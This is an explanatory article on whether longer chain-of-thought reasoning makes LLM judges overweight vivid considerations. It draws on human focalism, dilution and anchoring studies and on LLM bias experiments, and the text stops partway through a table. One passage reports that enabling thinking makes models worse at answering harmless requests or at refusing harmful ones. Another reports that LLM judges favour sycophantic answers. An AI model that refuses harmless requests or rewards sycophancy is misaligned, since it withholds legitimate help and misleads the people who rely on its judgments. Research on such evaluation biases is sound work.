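# Does longer reasoning make AI judges overweight salient considerations?

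## What it means for a judge to overweight a consideration

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score, compare or classify text. Such judges mark essays, pick the better of two chatbot answers, flag dangerous content and estimate how much harm a piece of advice could do. Many now write out long reasoning before they give a verdict. This often helps, but a judge that writes two thousand words about a case can devote most of them to one vivid risk, and its verdict may then rest on that risk more than it should. In humans, this error is called focalism, the tendency to judge by the thing in focus and neglect everything else that matters. Testing whether longer reasoning causes it in language models requires a way to decide how much weight a consideration should have, and a way to infer from a verdict how much weight the judge gave it.

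### What LLM judges do

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They mainly used two methods, single-answer grading, in which the model scores one text, and pairwise comparison, in which it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, a 2025 study, treats pairwise judging as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the label of the preferred response. The number of pairs to judge grows with the square of the number of competitors. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and its scores can drift when the judge model changes.

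A third common task is classification, usually into safe and unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that do this. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a classification and the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, and in some of its launches this kind of safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power.

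Harm severity is a form of scoring in which a judge's weights matter a good deal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper on training chatbots to answer risky questions safely, had a reasoning model grade responses on a four-level scale. The scale combines how bad a harm could be with how likely it is:

| Grade | Level | Rough description |
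|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible | The worst case is mild, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| 1 | Low | The worst case is moderate, but unlikely |
| 2 | Moderate | The worst case is moderate, and its likelihood is more than trivial |
| 3 | High | The worst case is severe, or a moderate or severe harm is likely |

These descriptions overlap. A response that would almost never hurt anyone, but could kill in rare cases, fits the second half of "Negligible" and the first half of "High". The grading prompt doesn't resolve the overlap. It instructs the model to identify the category of harm, reason about likelihood and severity, and output a number from 0 to 3, but it leaves out OpenAI's content policy. The judge therefore decides how much a remote catastrophe counts. Yuan and colleagues used these grades to report that, on biology prompts with potential for misuse, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from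 GPT-5 Thinking were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% for the older model o3.

### Chain of thought and reasoning budgets

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its verdict. At first, users got one by asking for it in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, which as a judge often accepted wrong answers to math problems it could solve on its own. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Asking for a chain of thought reduced the failures to 6, and providing a reference solution reduced them to 3.

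Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought without being told to, and they measure its length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's current guide for developers, its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The user can set a reasoning budget as a token limit or an effort level. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though few models offer all of them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance", under which its Claude models may skip the reasoning on an easy request at low settings but always reason at the highest. The simplest way to find out how reasoning affects a verdict is to run a model with and without its chain of thought, or with "thinking on" and "thinking off".

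### A verdict as a weighted sum

Suppose that a judge's score S is a weighted sum of the considerations in a case:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Each x is the size of one consideration as the judge perceives it, and each w is the influence of that consideration on the score. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a judge and a panel of doctors score a piece of medical advice for harm from 0 to 10. Both rate its worst case 9, its ordinary outcome 2 and its side effects 1. The doctors weight these at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives a score of 1.8 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 3.1. The judge weights them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives 4.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 5.3. The judge's score is higher because it overweights the worst case relative to the doctors.

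Such a sum predicts verdicts fairly well, although no language model literally computes it. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 LLM judges to compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, once overall and once on each of 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. They fitted one weight per attribute for each judge, and the resulting sums predicted about 82% of the judges' overall choices. Cao and colleagues add that the weights describe a judge's behavior, not its internal computation.

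Their results also show why x and w need separate treatment. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable opinion on insight found it more insightful. They disagreed about which quality should decide the winner. Cao and colleagues also refitted the weights on different halves of the data, and each judge's weights remained stable, so they are more than noise.

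### Measuring amplification

A single verdict doesn't show how much weight the judge gave each consideration, but an experimenter can change one feature of a case, leave the rest alone and measure how far the score moves. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Zheng and colleagues built an early set of these pairs from 23 chatbot answers that contained numbered lists, padding each answer with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time.

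For a salient consideration, the pair might consist of the medical advice above in two wordings. The plain version mentions the worst case in a subordinate clause. The salient version opens with it and describes it in detail. The facts and the stated odds are the same, so a judge with fixed weights would give both versions the same score. Amplification, A, is the growth in the gap between them as reasoning gets longer:

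A = (salient − plain, with long reasoning) − (salient − plain, with short reasoning)

Suppose the judge scores the salient version 3.6 and the plain one 3.1 after short reasoning, a gap of 0.5. If the scores after long reasoning are 5.3 and 3.9, the gap is 1.4, so A = 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The salient version's score rises by 1.7 points, but 0.8 of that isn't due to salience, because the plain version's score also rises by 0.8.

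Now suppose that long reasoning had produced scores of 4.6 and 4.1. Both are one point higher than before, so the gap is still 0.5 and A = 0. The judge has become equally harsher on both versions, but someone who looked only at the salient one could mistake the increase for extra weight on the salient consideration.

### Effects that resemble amplification

Harshness is one of several things that longer reasoning might change. A fuller equation leaves room for the others:

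S = b + k(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) + e

The constant b is the judge's general harshness, k scales the effect of every consideration equally, and e is random error. A judge that has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" also needs a threshold, t, above which it answers "unsafe". Amplification is a rise in the weight of the salient consideration, but a change in any other term can be mistaken for it.

**General harshness** varies widely between judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark student essays and found that their average severity differed by as much as 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All 12 correlated about equally well with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. Educational testers give severity its own term, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies such a model to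 LLM judges of summaries, subtracting the rater's severity from every score regardless of the text's quality. The severity term b cancels when we subtract the scores in a counterfactual pair, as it did with 4.6 and 4.1.

**A changed probability estimate** is harder to remove. Suppose the judge in the medical example put 0.2 on the worst case because it estimated the chance of that outcome at one in five. On longer reflection, it recalls some case reports and raises its estimate, perhaps correctly, to one in two. By the arithmetic above, its score could rise from 3.1 to 5.3 even though its attitude to severe harm has not changed. If the vivid wording caused the revision, A will still be positive for the counterfactual pair. To distinguish a changed estimate from overweighting, the experimenter has to specify the probability in the text of the case, or ask the judge for its estimate as well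 as its verdict.

**A changed threshold** affects judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. If a judge scores the salient version 3.6 and the other version 3.1, it flags neither at a threshold of 4, but flags only the salient one at a threshold of 3.3. The difference in flags rises from zero to its maximum, although both scores stay the same.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out faint signals, offers a partial remedy. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of harmful items that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate FA, the share of harmless items that it flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve:

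d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the judge separates harmful from harmless items. The criterion (c) is its threshold for flagging an item, and a lower c means it flags more. A judge with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has d′ = 2 and c = 0. One with 93% hits and 31% false alarms also has d′ = 2, but its c is −0.5. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the second judge's accuracy is about 81%, compared with 84% for the first, even though both separate the items equally well.

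Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift of this kind when they had five LLM judges check restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and the experiment varied how detailed that account was. The judges caught nearly all the planted errors in every condition. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The judges read the extra text rather than producing it, so the experiment does not test longer reasoning by the judge itself. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) comes closer, with models that must choose between answering a request and refusing it. Turning thinking on left 70–97% of the decisions unchanged. It mostly made models better at either refusing harmful requests or answering harmless ones, but worse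 at the other, and no model consistently improved on both.

**Greater confidence** corresponds to a larger k. If k rises from 1 to 1.5, scores of 3.6 and 3.1 become 5.4 and 4.65, and A is 0.25 even though the relative weights of the considerations have not changed. The same happens with a judge that reports probabilities. In the logistic model that Cao and colleagues fitted, doubling every term raises a 73% preference for one answer to 88%. A second counterfactual pair that varies an unremarkable consideration can reveal this kind of uniform increase. If the influence of that consideration has also grown by half, the increase was not specific to the salient one.

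**Loss of accuracy** may just be a larger random error, e. A judge that loses track of its reasoning in a long chain of thought will make more mistakes, but they cancel out over many pairs if they fall in all directions. A chain of thought can also improve accuracy. GPT-4's failures on math answers fell from 14 to 6 with one, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether it gave more or less weight to any feature of the answers.

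### Why overweighting needs an outside standard

A positive A means that a feature's influence has grown, which is sometimes appropriate. For example, a drug leaflet prints a warning about a fatal interaction in bold because the danger is serious. If a judge skims past the warning after short reasoning but takes it seriously after long reasoning, A will be positive and the judge will have improved. In the earlier medical example, the two wordings carried the same facts, so any difference in how the judge responded to them was an error. When the salient feature is itself a fact about the case, the experimenter needs an independent way to determine how much weight it deserves.

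Human judgment is one baseline for deciding whether a judge overweights a feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote counterfactual pairs for five features of chatbot answers, including list formatting and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They argue that correlations in ordinary data can't isolate a feature's effect because features often occur together. A longer answer, for example, may also contain more jargon. They had a model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite it again to remove the feature, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models tested picked the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people also liked lists, and reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, disagreed with the human majority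 on only about 15% of these pairs. By contrast, LLM judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Human preference is a usable standard for style, where much of the point is to please the reader. It is a weaker standard for harm, because people are prone to focalism themselves. A calculation is a better standard where the task allows one. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models classified texts after reading what share of the texts belonged to a given class. If that share rises from 20% to 80%, probability theory requires the log-odds of the answer to shift by ln 16, or 2.77. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, shifted by only 6–51% of that amount. They underweighted a number stated plainly in the prompt, so a prominent consideration can still count for too little. The calculation assumes that the stated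 share is reliable and stable, and discounting it can be reasonable where circumstances change.

A third option is to stipulate the weights, as the imaginary panel of doctors did, or to infer them from labels that an institution already trusts. Cao and colleagues inferred them by refitting the attribute weights to reference labels while leaving the attribute judgments unchanged. This raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. The judges' original weights were off by that standard, though different labels would have implied different weights.

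### What a good test requires

The comparison has to use the same model with thinking on and off, because a model that reasons and one that does not will usually differ in training as well. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) made this comparison for five models on 100 moral scenarios and found that between 1% and 9% of the yes-or-no verdicts changed when thinking was on. However, one of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, could only be set to minimal thinking, not turned off completely. The newest models make the comparison harder. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests with the effort set to "none", and AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 among the models whose thinking users cannot disable. With these models, researchers can only compare less reasoning with more.

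The test also needs counterfactual pairs, with both versions of each case run at both reasoning lengths and enough repetitions to average out random error. Without the plain version, there is no way to subtract general harshness. Each case also needs a correct answer or weight that comes from outside the judge, because otherwise a positive A could equally be an improvement.

Finally, the researcher has to record how many reasoning tokens the model actually wrote. Madur used each provider's lightest available reasoning setting, except for GPT-5.5, which used a medium one, and the average per verdict ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Raising the token limit does not guarantee longer reasoning. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote 116 to 118 tokens on average whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. An experiment that compared those two limits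 would have found no amplification because the model wrote about the same amount of reasoning under both.

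## Human focalism and what longer thought does to it

The idea that longer reasoning might make a judge fixate on one consideration comes from research on people. Two teams of psychologists independently described focalism at the end of the 1990s. Both varied what people thought about, not how long they thought, and one found that extra thinking made forecasts more accurate.

### Imagining life in California

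Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own lives. Others rated the life they expected a student with the same values and interests to have at another university, in their own region or the other one. Both groups rated life overall and 11 aspects of it, such as job prospects, safety and winter weather, from −5 to +5. The table shows how far the ratings for California exceeded those for the Midwest, after adjustment for demographic differences.

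| California minus Midwest | Students rating themselves | Midwesterners' predictions | Californians' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |

Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be happier. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which "the attended subset is overweighted relative to the unattended subset". Students imagining life in the other region think about what is different there, mostly the weather, while those who live there think about classes, friends and money, and rarely consider the weather when rating their lives as a whole.

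A claim of overweighting needs an outside standard, and the students' ratings of their own lives provide one. They also help to separate errors about the size of a consideration from errors about its weight. Californians judged the climate gap almost correctly, at 2.45 points against an actual 2.35, yet they predicted an overall gap in happiness of 0.64 where there was none. That looks like too much weight on climate. However, they also imagined a gap in cultural opportunities that barely existed, and Schkade and Kahneman found that either factor could statistically account for the predicted difference in happiness. The importance ratings are more direct evidence about weights. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the importance of climate-related aspects of life at 3.28 for someone in the other region and 3.06 for someone in their own, a small but statistically solid difference.

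Climate gained importance only when the task itself required students to think about a different place. Half of the students read beforehand that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being, and their importance ratings were no different from the other half's.

Schkade and Kahneman also asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Those who had never known a paraplegic guessed that bad moods outnumbered good ones, by 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed the reverse, 20% bad and 53% good. This second group presumably knew more about the rest of a paraplegic's life, though they may have differed from the first group in other ways.

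### A diary that made forecasts more moderate

If focalism comes from leaving things out, reminding people of those things should reduce it. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Focalism* with 88 football fans at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech. A month or two before the two teams met, the fans predicted how happy they would be on the days after a win and after a loss. About half of them first filled in a questionnaire they thought was unrelated. They estimated how many hours they would spend on 10 ordinary activities on a particular day soon after the game, then wrote down what they expected to be doing in each hour of that day. These fans predicted that they would think less about the game in the following days, and that its result would affect their happiness less, than the other fans did.

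A later experiment compared forecasts with actual happiness. Fans who had not filled in the diary expected a win to raise their happiness by 1.43 points on a nine-point scale, but when the team won, they were 0.14 points below their usual level. Fans who had filled it in expected a rise of only 0.08 points and ended up 0.54 below their usual level. The experiment had only 27 participants, and the direct test of whether the diary reduced the error was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Forecasts did become more moderate in all four published diary experiments, including one in which 62 students merely described a typical weekday.

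Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the diary worked because fans imagined that a dull afternoon of studying would cancel out the joy of winning. They had 73 students complete a diary that either mixed pleasant and unpleasant activities or listed only neutral ones, such as cooking, and then imagine a fatal accident in space. Both versions moderated the forecasts about equally, so it seems to have been enough for the students to realize that other things would occupy their minds. That belief is accurate, at least for football. When Wilson and colleagues asked fans what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a game, only 3 of 283 answers mentioned it.

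The fans with the diary thought more before forecasting than the others did, and their forecasts were better, so more thought does not always mean more focalism. But their extra thought was all about things other than the game. No group spent the same few minutes thinking harder about the game, so the experiments show that broadening attention helps, but not what dwelling on the game does. The logic of focalism suggests that dwelling would make the error worse.

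Two limits apply to any comparison with LLM judges. First, an exaggerated forecast isn't always a sign of focalism. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists several errors people make in predicting their feelings, and Wilson and colleagues point out that people underestimate how well they will come to terms with bad news, an error that has nothing to do with attention to other events. They also doubted that a diary would much improve forecasts about winning the lottery or becoming paralyzed. Second, the fans had to recall the rest of their lives from memory, while an LLM judge usually has the whole case in its prompt. If such a judge neglects something, it does so despite having read it, and a reminder may or may not fix that.

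### When dwelling distorts a judgment

The best-known evidence that thinking can spoil a judgment is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), which compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of trained experts. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who did not. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 without the analysis and 0.11 with it, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader excerpt from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks. The usual explanation is that people asked for reasons come up with ones that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and then give them too much weight.

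This is close to what amplification would look like in a judge that writes out its reasoning, but Newell and Shanks raise several doubts about it. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they wrote their reasons from memory. In an early version of the experiment, students who wrote their reasons straight after each jam agreed better with the experts, although only five students did this. The students' ratings also matched their written reasons very closely, perhaps because they expected someone to check for consistency. And taste is unusually hard to describe, whereas a judge that reads an essay or medical advice is working with something already in words.

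Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, in which 243 students chose college courses, complicates the contrast between dwelling and broadening. Some students analyzed their reasons, as with the jams. Others broadened their attention by rating every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler concluded that analyzing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, whereas rating many attributes can make the options look more alike. Broader attention helped the football fans because they had neglected something important, but it may not help someone who adds minor attributes to an already sound judgment.

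A changed judgment is also not necessarily worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) note that thinking about reasons can change an attitude when a contrary reason happens to be salient, but concede that the new attitude might be better informed. And expert opinion is a debatable standard for which jam a person should enjoy.

The jam study encouraged the broader claim that people choose better after a period of distraction than after deliberating. In an early experiment that Newell and Shanks describe, 60% of participants picked the best of four cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% after conscious thought. Later experiments have not supported this claim. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, reported further failures to replicate the effect, and in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option however they had spent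 the time. Newell and Shanks also report that when participants rated how important each attribute was to them, most chose the option their own ratings favored, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once. For these choices, the amount of thought seems to have made little difference to how people weighed the attributes.

Explaining something that might happen has a more consistent effect. Hirt and Markman, in a 1995 paper on correcting this bias, summarize earlier work, including a 1991 review by Koehler, in which people who had imagined or explained a hypothetical outcome rated it as more likely than did people who had not. To explain how a team might win, a person has to assume temporarily that it wins and look for facts that fit, without doing the same for a loss. A judge that spends several paragraphs working out how a drug combination could kill someone might likewise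 raise its estimate of how likely death is, which is different from giving the risk of death more weight.

The psychologist Abraham Tesser found in the 1970s that merely thinking about something can make an attitude toward it more extreme in the direction it already leaned. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) use this idea in *Accountability* to predict that people who think harder will make bolder predictions when several pieces of evidence agree. In the equation for a judge's score, Tesser's effect resembles an increase in k rather than in any single weight.

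### Why jury discussions are a different case

Deliberation can also mean discussion in a group. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book in which Sunstein, Schkade and three colleagues reported about twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries. One main finding was that awards become larger and more variable when jurors decide together. In one experiment, over 3,000 people eligible for jury service formed more than 500 mock juries. Each juror privately recorded a preferred award before the discussion, and the jury's award was systematically higher than the median of those preferences. The researchers' explanation was that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

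That explanation depends on jurors hearing each other. A person thinking alone doesn't hear arguments from five or eleven other people or have to agree on a figure with them. The result might be relevant to a panel of LLM judges that debate a case, but it is weak evidence about a single judge with a long chain of thought. The comparison also covers only the total award, so it can't show whether jurors gave extra weight to a gruesome injury or were harsher in general.

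### Considering the opposite

Some experiments have directed people's thoughts toward what they were neglecting. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that many biases come from the same failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 people in all, one on how people assimilate new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test a first impression of someone's personality. People who considered the opposite possibility showed less bias, whether they were told to consider it or the materials made it more salient. Telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible worked less well, evidently because they needed to know where to direct their effort.

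Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), applied the same method to anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. Researchers have since tested language models for anchoring too. Mussweiler and colleagues assumed that an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it, so that a high asking price makes people think of an item's good points. Having experts in a real-world setting list arguments against the anchor reduced its effect. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments added together, which suggests that the counterarguments offset the anchor's effect but did not stop it from operating.

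Hirt and Markman found that explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not just the opposite one, could reduce the bias that comes from explaining only one outcome, because it led people to consider further possibilities. This is encouraging for long reasoning, which has more room for alternatives. But in all of these experiments, the experimenters prompted people to consider alternatives, so the results don't show that people who are only given more time will think of the opposite by themselves.

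### Accountability and the dilution effect

Thorough thinking has a different drawback when much of the available information is irrelevant. People who learn that a student studies three hours a week predict poor grades. When they also learn that he is cheerful and plays tennis, they predict grades closer to average, even though neither detail has anything to do with grades. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Irrelevant details reduce the influence of the consideration that should dominate the judgment.

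Tetlock and Boettger expected people to be more prone to dilution if they had to justify themselves. They gave 160 students descriptions of a student named Robert and a psychotherapy patient named David, and asked them to predict Robert's grade point average and estimate how likely David was to be a child abuser. Half expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview afterwards. The others were told their answers were confidential. Both groups had five minutes to think about each description and write down their thoughts, so accountability changed how they used the time but didn't give them more of it.

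Some students learned only how many hours Robert studied, and others also received irrelevant details. A third group received additional relevant facts that pointed the same way, such as that he found his courses interesting. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, the figure students were told to use if they had no useful information.

| What students learned about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
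|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and further relevant facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |

When students saw only the study hours, accountability made little difference. When they also saw irrelevant details, the accountable students almost stopped using the hours. The details should have had no weight. If we treat each prediction as a weighted average in which the details point to a grade of 3.0, these figures imply that the details together had about 0.8 times the weight of the study hours for unaccountable students and 4.6 times for accountable students.

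The students' notes suggest how this happened. One accountable student took the fact that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed that he was superficial. Tetlock and Boettger call this "interpretive overkill". Students with more complex notes made more moderate predictions when the details were irrelevant and tended to make more extreme ones when the additional facts were relevant. In the last row of the table, accountable students also made more extreme predictions than the others, so they weren't just being cautious. They used more of the information they were given, but they were no better at telling which parts of it were relevant.

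The predictions about David followed the same pattern. However, differences in the complexity of the notes explained only part of the effect of accountability, and each cell of the design had just 10 students.

The evidence for the basic dilution effect has since weakened. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade prediction task with 796 people in a preregistered study, with the design and analysis fixed in advance, and found no dilution. They did not test accountability, but if irrelevant details do not normally dilute predictions, it is less clear what accountability would magnify. Results from auditors are also mixed. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that earlier researchers had found dilution in auditors' judgments, but that making the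 auditors accountable had not changed its size.

Richer irrelevant material may still do harm. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students predict other students' grades from relevant information such as previous grades, and in some cases also from an interview. The interviews made the predictions worse. Interviewers formed impressions just as confidently when the interviewee was secretly answering at random. An interview is more vivid than a list of hobbies, so the students could equally have been overweighting something salient. Dilution and overweighting are the same error when the irrelevant material is what stands out, but opposite errors when the main cue stands out, because dilution takes weight away from that cue.

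### What these findings predict for a judge

Human research therefore supports three predictions about longer reasoning, depending on what the extra reasoning is about. If a judge keeps returning to the salient consideration, that consideration should gain weight (amplification). If the judge turns to important matters it had neglected, their weight should rise and the error should shrink (correction). If it works through everything in the prompt and finds some significance in all of it, the result should be dilution.

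The earlier medical example, with its harm ratings of 9, 2 and 1, can show how these differ. Suppose an LLM judge puts a weight of 0.4 on the worst case after short reasoning. Suppose the text also contains an irrelevant detail, its polite tone, which the judge would rate 0 for harm if it counted it. With full correction, the judge would use the same weights as the doctors.

| | Worst case | Ordinary outcome | Side effects | Polite tone | Score |
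|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Long reasoning, amplification | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Long reasoning, correction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Long reasoning, dilution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Amplification is easy to distinguish because only it raises the weight on the worst case. Correction and dilution both reduce that weight from 0.4 to 0.2, so an experiment that varied only the worst case would find the same improvement under both. A second counterfactual pair that varies the ordinary outcome would separate them, because the weight on that outcome rises to 0.5 under correction and falls to 0.2 under dilution. A third pair, with and without the polite tone, would show whether the judge had started to count the tone, which it should ignore.

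## Human decision biases in models given more time to think

If putting thoughts into words makes people worse at a task, a chain of thought might make language models worse at it too. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt to predict where reasoning hurts models from where it hurts people. The prediction held for three of the six tasks tested. Later experiments on decision biases have also had mixed results. Reasoning leaves anchoring roughly unchanged and sharply reduces some stereotyped associations, but it can increase the effect of an induced emotion.

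### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

Liu and colleagues tested several models on each of six tasks from psychology, with and without a chain of thought. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The logic figures come from the largest of three sets of sentence pairs, and the apartment figures are averages over three levels of difficulty.

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
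|---|---|---|
| Recognize strings that follow an artificial grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Pick out a face seen earlier | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles, with exceptions to a rule | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Spot a logical inconsistency | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Judge the water level in a tilting cup | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choose the best of four apartments | 61% correct | 63% correct |

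With more time to think, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less accurate on the grammar task. All six models tested on faces got worse at recognizing them, and all three that attempted the vehicle task needed more than twice as many passes. The largest loss Liu and colleagues report, 36 points on the grammar task, comes from comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o, so differences in training may explain part of it.

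The other tasks did not follow the human pattern. Chain of thought greatly improved GPT-4o's score on the logic task but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by five points on the same sentence pairs, and it made no significant difference to any model's answers about cups. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had read plenty of formal logic, unlike the people in the original experiment, and had no physical experience of tilting a cup. Tasks that people get wrong were still a good place to look for failures. When Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without a chain of thought, none showed as large an average loss as their own 50 comparisons.

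Most of these results concern accuracy, but the vehicle task also offers evidence about how models weigh considerations. A model labeled ten vehicles one at a time, choosing between two labels, and was given the right answer after each. It went through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time. The license plate identified each vehicle exactly, and the correct labels from earlier passes were still in the prompt, so a model could look them up. Answering directly, GPT-4o got all ten right by the second or third pass. With a chain of thought, it still averaged about eight after 15 passes, the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature alone. Random mistakes would be unlikely to level off at that score, so it is plausible that, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the model favored a rule that seemed to generalize and neglected the plates when it reasoned first.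 When they told the models to match license plates, the disadvantage disappeared.

Choosing an apartment is closer to what an LLM judge does, because the model has to combine 80 good, bad and neutral features into one verdict. Chain of thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy on this task from 64% to 76%, apparently because the model could go through the features and add up their importance. Accuracy here means agreement with another model, GPT-4o, which rated how each feature would affect an average tenant. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference from humans to memory, since a model can reread every statement. But the human result comes from research on distraction and choice that later experiments failed to support, so there may be no human effect to explain.

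### Six biases at several lengths of reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, by Obada Kraishan, measures the influence of irrelevant features directly, whereas in the vehicle task the extra weight on the rule has to be inferred from a plateau. Kraishan gave seven models 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases, in 12,350 calls. Each scenario has a control version and a treatment version, which adds or changes a feature that should make no difference. The scenarios come from a benchmark of 30,000 tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues introduced in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In one of the benchmark's anchoring tests, a marketing manager decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version begins with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate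 more than 87%.

Kraishan ran each version ten times and calculated a signed bias score:

s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average positions of the chosen options in the treatment and control versions, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction the bias predicts for people. The score s is the gap in a counterfactual pair, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. If the average choice rises from option 5 in the control version to option 7 in the treatment version on an 11-option scale, and k is +1, then s = 2/10 = 0.2. If longer reasoning amplified the bias, s would move further from zero.

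Kraishan first compared the size of the shifts, regardless of direction, in reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same family. The reasoning models were more biased by 0.031 on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .157; 95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). The non-reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen had average shifts of about 0.24 to 0.29. The data therefore make it unlikely that reasoning greatly reduces bias overall, but they are compatible with reasoning increasing it by a quarter.

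### Requested and realized reasoning

Kraishan also wanted to know whether bias changes with the amount of reasoning, but that amount was hard to control. Kraishan sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passes them on to different providers, and set reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the models wrote.

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
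|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
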